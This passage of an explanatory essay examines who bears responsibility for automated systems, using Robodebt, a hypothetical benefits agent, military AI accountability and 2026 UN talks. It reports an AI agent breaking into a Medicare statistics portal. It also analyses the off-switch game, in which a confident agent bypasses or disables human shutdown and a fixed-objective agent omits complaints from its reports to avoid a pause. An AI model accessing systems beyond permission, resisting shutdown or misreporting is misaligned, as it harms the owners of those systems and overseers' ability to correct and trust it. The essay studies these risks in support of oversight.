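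Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the scheme's legality". QLS Proctor, a legal magazine, also quotes her describing the affair as one of "venality, incompetence and cowardice". These faults call for different degrees of blame, since an official who keeps quiet out of cowardice knows the scheme is unlawful, and an incompetent one may not.

If the scheme had raised debts at an even pace, stopping it one year earlier would have spared about 90,000 people.

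### Whether failing to stop is a lighter wrong

People often judge someone who starts a harmful process more harshly than someone who fails to stop it. For example, a passer-by who ignores a drowning man seems less guilty than someone who pushed him in. This distinction makes sense in ordinary life because people can usually avoid causing harm themselves, but nobody can prevent every harm they hear about, so a duty to prevent harm needs limits.

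This reasoning does little to excuse a lifeguard, who has accepted the job of rescuing swimmers. The head of service at the benefits office is in a similar position, because the city gave that person the authority to halt the agent and nobody else can do it for the families.

An organisation that lets an automated scheme continue is also acting, because it keeps paying for the software, sending letters and collecting money. Each new Robodebt notice was something the government did to another person, even if no minister made a new decision that day.

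The person who could stop a system also tends to know more than the person who started it. The director may have bought the benefits agent in good faith, based on a successful trial. Six months later, the head of service can look at appeals, error rates and complaints from staff. As this evidence accumulates, the head of service has less excuse for not knowing about any problems.

Still, an official who fails to stop a scheme is usually responsible for harm to fewer people than whoever started it. If she takes over in the third year, she is not responsible for the people harmed in the first two, although she may have a duty to repay them. She may also have tried to stop the scheme and failed. If Leon's account is right, she did part of what her position required by pressing the minister to end Robodebt, and he was then more responsible than she was for the decision to continue. For people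 harmed after an official could have acted, a knowing failure to stop the scheme can be as serious a wrong as starting it.

Officials also have an incentive to wait. Pausing the benefits agent ends its savings immediately, and critics will notice if the pause proves unnecessary. An official who lets it run may face no criticism for years and may have left by then. The commission recommended amending the law to make clear that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads, which would make it harder to escape scrutiny by leaving.

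### The Medicare portal breach

Even a conscientious official can't stop something she hasn't heard about. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

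Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
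| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other national bodies have heard | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs, which may excuse much of the first delay. The 29 days between the internal record and the email are harder to justify. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia could have checked that inbox more often, but it could do nothing about the breach in the 83 days before the email arrived.

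The breach did little direct damage. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said it involved aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent kept its access, so an earlier warning might not have changed what the agent did. But Services Australia had no reason to repair the weakness until it learned of it, and another intruder could have exploited the weakness before then.

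The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* that the government backed all 18 recommendations in November.

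A city needs similar warnings from its supplier. If the supplier of the benefits agent learns from one customer that the agent misreads seasonal workers' payslips, the supplier should tell a named person at every other customer within a day or so. Without that warning, the head of service has a good excuse for leaving the agent on, and the supplier bears more of the responsibility for the suspensions that follow.

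### The off-switch game

An autonomous system might also interfere with people's attempts to stop it. Even without an instinct for survival, a system has a reason to stay on if it cannot reach its objective while it is off, whatever that objective is.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a system would leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but may be unsure what that is. It has a plan whose value to the human is U, which could be positive or negative, and it chooses among three moves:

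1. Carry out the plan without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the off switch. The result is worth U.
2. Tell the human about the plan and wait. She can allow it, for a result worth U, or switch the robot off, for a result worth 0.
3. Switch itself off, for a result worth 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot can therefore expect at least as much from waiting as from acting alone:

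E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over all the values of U that the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of waiting, which lets the human remove the bad cases. The right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. The left side is strictly larger if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the benefits agent plans to suspend a group of families. The plan is worth +10 if they are committing fraud and −10 if they are innocent. The table compares the expected value of acting at once with that of waiting for the head of service to decide, both if the head is always right and if the head makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

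| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the agent is 60% confident in its plan, it does much better by waiting for the human, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If it is 100% confident, it gains nothing by waiting, and loses if she can make mistakes, so its best move is to bypass her. When the stakes are equal, as in this example, an agent that favours its plan should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

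The argument depends on the human's choice carrying information about the plan. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and would do at least as well by acting on its own judgment or switching itself off.

### Objections to the game

A robot may have good reason to bypass a human who makes poor decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But this exception is dangerous if the system itself decides whom it applies to, because an agent that wrongly considered the head of service incompetent would have the same reason to ignore her.

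A designer also has to avoid making a robot too uncertain. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain may resist an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. If the benefits agent asked about every claim, it would offer the office little advantage over its old procedure.

A later version of the model treats the human's instructions as signals from which the robot estimates what she wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot will defer, however. The proof assumes that the human and the robot share knowledge of the robot's starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

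A robot can become less uncertain as it learns about people, and in the original game this also gives it less reason to wait. It may therefore be safest when it is new, which is when people are already watching it most closely.

The most serious limitation for the benefits office is that the game has only one human, the person who holds the switch. The robot serves that person rather than the families. If the head of service cares only about savings, an agent that defers perfectly will stop when savings are at risk but carry on when only the families are at risk.

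The game also describes an ideal decision-maker, so it does not show that an AI agent trained in some other way will weigh its options like this. A developer can instead train a model not to resist shutdown, as OpenAI says it aims to do, and a buyer can put the switch outside the agent's reach. For example, the city's bank could refuse the agent's instructions as soon as the head of service withdrew the agent's authorisation.

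### How the objective affects stopping

Even so, the game shows how an early choice about a system can affect whether people can stop it later. An agent whose fixed objective is "money recovered" recovers nothing during a pause. If it were capable enough to recognize this, it would have a reason to avoid being paused, perhaps by leaving complaints out of its reports. If it were instead designed to treat that figure as uncertain evidence of what the city wants, it would have a reason to report the complaints and let the head of service decide.

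The objective also affects the people around the agent. If the director judges the head of service by money recovered, a pause will look like a failure. A manager who is certain that the target is right will see complaints as obstacles, much as the robot that is certain of its objective treats an imperfect human as one. The director could keep it possible to stop the agent by counting wrongful suspensions against the target and promising that nobody will be punished for ordering a pause in good faith.

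### Why retirement is hard

A system that works reasonably well can become hard to remove. Suppose the office used to have 20 caseworkers who each investigated five suspicious claims a day. After buying the agent, it keeps only five caseworkers. If it retires the agent, they can investigate only 25 of the 100 suspicious claims that arrive each day. The office must hire more people, tolerate more fraud or keep an agent it no longer trusts.

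When an office cuts jobs, it also loses skills. The remaining caseworkers may have spent years approving flags without building a case from the original documents, and new employees may never have learned how. The office could prevent some of this by having staff decide a random sample of claims each month without seeing the agent's output. That would keep them in practice and let the office measure how often the agent is wrong.

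The contract can also make the system hard to retire. Unless the office negotiated exit terms when it bought the system, it may owe fees for several more years or be unable to move its records. Families with open appeals will also need the agent's logs after the office shuts the agent down.

Knight's experience shows the danger of retiring a system only partly. The company stopped using Power Peg but for nine years left it on its servers, where a reused setting could reactivate it. To retire the benefits agent properly, the office would have to delete the agent's access rights, remove the software and cancel any scheduled suspensions.

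### What a review should decide

Review comes last among the IEEE's nine lifecycle stages, but an organisation can review a system at any time and should do so after a serious failure. For the benefits agent, a review should settle:

- whether the agent still does better than the alternatives now available;
- which households and actions it may continue to handle;
- which past suspensions staff must re-examine, including those nobody appealed;
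- what error rate would trigger an automatic pause, and who could lift it;
- when the permission to use the agent expires.

A review can be too narrow. In October 2011, less than a year before its largest loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for changes that would prevent only an exact repeat of an earlier problem. If the benefits agent fails on seasonal workers, the office should check other families with irregular incomes.

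The expiry date also changes who has to act. Without one, the agent runs until someone has the courage to stop it. If permission lapses every six months, the agent stops unless the head of service signs a renewal after reading the latest error rates. The head of service might still sign without reading them, but would then have actively chosen to keep the agent running.

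## Whether early or late choices carry more weight

The head of service knows far more about the agent when she renews its permission than the director did at purchase, but she can do less for the families it has already harmed. Researchers on military AI disagree about whether the early or late stages of a system's life deserve more attention and accountability.

### The case for early choices

Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, argue that the international debate on autonomous weapons starts too late in a weapon's lifecycle. People usually ask who will be responsible if a weapon misidentifies a target and attacks a civilian, which starts from the moment of use and makes it sound as if the machine decided. Conn and Bode would rather ask who permitted the weapon's use, who developed and tested it, and how responsibility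 passed from one group to the next.

Conn and Bode contrast military AI systems with conventional weapons. When a shell lands in the wrong place, investigators can usually trace the failure to the person who fired it, to a flaw that a developer or buyer let through, or to physical damage. AI systems are harder to predict, and armies want them partly for places where communications fail and nobody could call them back. People have clearer control during research, design, testing and purchase, when they can still change the system or reject it. They conclude that accountability should extend to the people who make these early choices, and that states may need new laws for this.

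However, someone can have clear control over a system without controlling its effects. An engineer can decide exactly how a weapon recognises a tank without knowing where anyone will use the weapon. Conn and Bode also write about legal responsibility and about accountability, in the sense of having to answer for one's actions. The engineer may owe an explanation for a design choice without deserving blame for a death.

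Most of their recommendations concern what people at one stage owe to those at the next:

- Someone at each stage is accountable and passes on what they know about the system.
- Testing starts during development and continues throughout the system's life.
- Users receive training repeatedly, including on what the system cannot do.
- Testers report any sign that users are turning into "button pushers".
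- Everyone documents who is responsible for what, which Conn and Bode consider most important.

They also recommend "policy knots", a model in which policymakers, developers and users stay in regular contact because each group's choices affect the others. In the benefits office, a caseworker might tell the seller that her screen hides the family's documents, and the city council might then forbid suspensions until the seller fixes the screen.

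Another proposal is to use human readiness levels. Engineers already rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale that NASA developed. The human readiness scale also runs from 1 to 9, but it rates how thoroughly a project team has evaluated whether people can use the system. The benefits agent might run without a fault and score highly on NASA's scale before anyone has watched a caseworker use it with 100 flags in her queue. The US Department of Defense adopted a standard for human readiness levels in 2025. Early research suggests that using them leads project teams to pay more attention to users, but that is not yet evidence of fewer accidents.

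### What the experts suggested

The AutoPractices Project offers some support for this view. Its toolkit lists 11 practices for the stage before development, more than for any other stage, compared with 8 for testing, 3 for procurement and 6 for the two stages in which armed forces use the system. Most of what the project's 49 participants said concerned the early stages, which the project takes as a sign of their importance.

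The number of practices is a poor measure of influence. One practice, implementing a risk assessment framework, appears four times in the list. Two of the three procurement practices are ways of carrying out earlier decisions, so their low number doesn't mean that purchases have little influence.

The project's method also limits what its evidence can show. The AutoPractices Project's interim report, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), explains that the team invited people for their expertise and asked them optional, open questions, and not everyone discussed every stage. The team had drafted some likely themes from the literature beforehand, though it says these did not dictate the analysis. The project also assumed from the start that human agency needs strengthening across the whole lifecycle. The report cites *Ensuring the exercise of human agency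 in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025), which describes the international initiatives so far as overlapping lists of non-binding principles.

A consultation like this is a good way to turn such principles into practical steps, because experienced people know which safeguards organisations neglect. But it can't show how much any step changes what a weapon does. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar projects that did and did not follow the step.

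Several early practices exist to make later choices possible. Before development, for example, decision-makers should settle how a person can override the system, whether to limit the speed of decisions, and how long it may run before someone tests it again. If nobody plans for an override at that stage, the operator may not have one later.

### Limits fixed in advance

Wood (2026) goes further and argues that people can control a weapon that nobody can supervise or override after launch. Critics such as Human Rights Watch have insisted on human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Wood replies that this standard would also rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades. In his view, control can come from limits that people set beforehand:

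- Equipment: a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.
- Time and place: the weapon works only in a chosen area and switches itself off after an hour.
- Target criteria: the weapon attacks only objects that match a certain profile, and never those with markings on a "no-strike" list.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

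Requiring several sensors to agree can reduce mistakes further. If two sensors each mistake a bulldozer for a tank 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But a bulldozer is both heavy and loud, so when one sensor mistakes it for a tank, the other may well do the same, and both could be wrong close to 10% of the time.

Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has already decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over their judgment. A program that recommends targets can be will-offloading even if a human approves every strike.

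Wood's standard for control is low, though. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using that control criminally. He also rejects the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. He accepts that a weapon could therefore be under control in his sense and still be wrong to use. His argument also assumes that commanders act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

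*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording such limits in an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Control directives are meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as defences against cyberattacks, or so slowly that people's attention drifts, such as undersea patrols.

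The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones. The directive would then set out the system's abilities, the conditions and missions it covers, the legal duties, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must record for later review. A commander who had received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible for the result, just as a misinformed patient has not really consented.

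Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that care directives often fail to achieve what matters. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. Devitt answers that a machine can be restricted to a few functions and cannot change its mind about the agreement. But care directives fail largely because circumstances change, and circumstances change in war too. The idea therefore seems most promising where little can change, as when a ship far from civilian traffic defends itself against missiles. The two documents also differ morally, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander mostly accepts them on behalf of other people.

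### The case for the point of use

People who set limits in advance have to rely on predictions. In Wood's example, the commander expects no farmers at night, but during the harvest some may work until morning. Only someone who sees the field that night can know that the large, loud machine in it is a combine harvester.

Defenders of early limits can reply that a person who is present may also fail to notice that conditions differ from the plan. Bode (2026) suggests giving users other sources of information to check an AI system's output against, and ways to report problems to the people who built it. These measures help only if the user has time. When she doesn't, the designer could make an autonomous weapon abandon its attack whenever conditions differ from the plan, but the weapon can detect only the differences that someone thought to include.

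The law of war is another reason to concentrate on use. Article 57 of the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Devitt notes that commanders must make this proportionality judgment themselves, and that courts compare it with what a reasonable commander would have done. A designer could not make that judgment for them, because the advantage of destroying a particular bridge depends on the battle.

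The article supports commanders' responsibility more than last-moment supervision, since it also covers planning. It does require people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is hard with a weapon that nobody can call back. Conn and Bode would leave commanders with all of these duties, but argue that a commander's judgment depends on what the developers and testers have recorded. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* similarly holds that commanders remain legally accountable whatever role AI plays, but warns that they may struggle to exercise that responsibility when a system generates targets faster than people can review them.

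Another worry is that holding people responsible for earlier choices will dilute everyone's responsibility. If forty engineers, buyers and testers all answer for an attack, the commander can blame any of them. This need not happen, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to share out, and a commander is no less careless because a designer was careless too. But people may judge otherwise. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to their story about a bank hack, participants rated the user who had set only a goal as less of a cause. Assigning specific duties in advance, as Thompson recommends, would make it harder to shift the blame.

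Accountability also has limits. Conn and Bode mention AI researchers at commercial companies who may not anticipate that their programs will be used in weapons. A researcher who could not reasonably have foreseen this use lacks the knowledge that blame requires, even if the weapon depends heavily on her work. The company that later adapts her program for a missile knows how it will be used, so it cannot be excused on the same grounds.

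### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that helps explain this disagreement. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Blame requires both a causal contribution and knowledge, or at least the ability to find out. If Collingridge is right, causal influence tends to peak early and knowledge late, so the people with the most influence often know little, and vice versa.

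Suppose the benefits agent has a flaw that will cause 400 innocent families to lose their income, at an even rate over two years. The director could prevent all the harm by refusing to buy the agent, but has only a slight suspicion that something is wrong. After a year, the head of service has an audit showing that the agent is almost certainly flawed.

| | Director, at purchase | Head of service, a year later |
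|---|---|---|
| Families a different choice would spare | 400 | 200 |
| Probability they give to the flaw | 5% | 90% |
| Expected number of families harmed by going ahead | 20 | 180 |

The director's choice affects twice as many families, but the head of service knowingly accepts nine times as much expected harm. On these figures, the director contributed more to the outcome and the head of service is more to blame.

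The result depends on whether the director could have known more. If a cheap trial would have raised the probability to 90% before the purchase, the expected harm of going ahead would have been 360 families, and skipping the trial was a serious failure. Testing lets a buyer learn more while change is still easy. A buyer can also address the other half of the dilemma by keeping change possible for longer, for instance by signing a contract it can leave and retaining caseworkers who know how to investigate a claim.

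### Where the pattern breaks down

Collingridge's pattern does not fit every AI system. A company that updates its software after release can use what it has learned from all its customers to change every copy within days. Anthropic, for example, changed the default permissions in Claude Code after collecting data on how people had used the old ones. In such cases, the supplier's influence and knowledge can both be greatest late in the system's life. A supplier that knows about a flaw and leaves it in place then cannot excuse itself by claiming ignorance or lack of control.

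Updates don't fully remove the dilemma. Each new version may behave in ways nobody has observed, so some of what people knew about the old one no longer applies. Customers may also be unable to update the system themselves. And a supplier can't bring back the caseworkers the city dismissed because of the benefits agent, even though it can replace the agent's model overnight.

In other cases, people can foresee the harm from the start. Anyone could have worked out by hand that Robodebt's income averaging would invent debts for people with irregular earnings. Its planners had both the influence to change the scheme and the means to foresee this problem, so the dilemma does not excuse them.

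Some weapons make the problem worse. If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, human influence over it ends before anyone learns what it has found. If the weapon also keeps learning in the field, like the machines Matthias describes, tests done before its release become a less reliable guide to what it will do.

### The UN talks in late 2026

States negotiating over autonomous weapons face the same dilemma. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups want rules before these weapons become too common to regulate easily.

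The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

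The draft combines early and late control. Wood reports that the experts replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Their 2025 version required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable and explainable to those responsible for its use. Designers and testers would have to do much of the work to meet this requirement, but success depends on what the user can understand.

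In November, the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) said before the meeting that the United States would probably oppose talks on a binding treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

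The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". The convention works by consensus, so a single country could block an accord in 2028.
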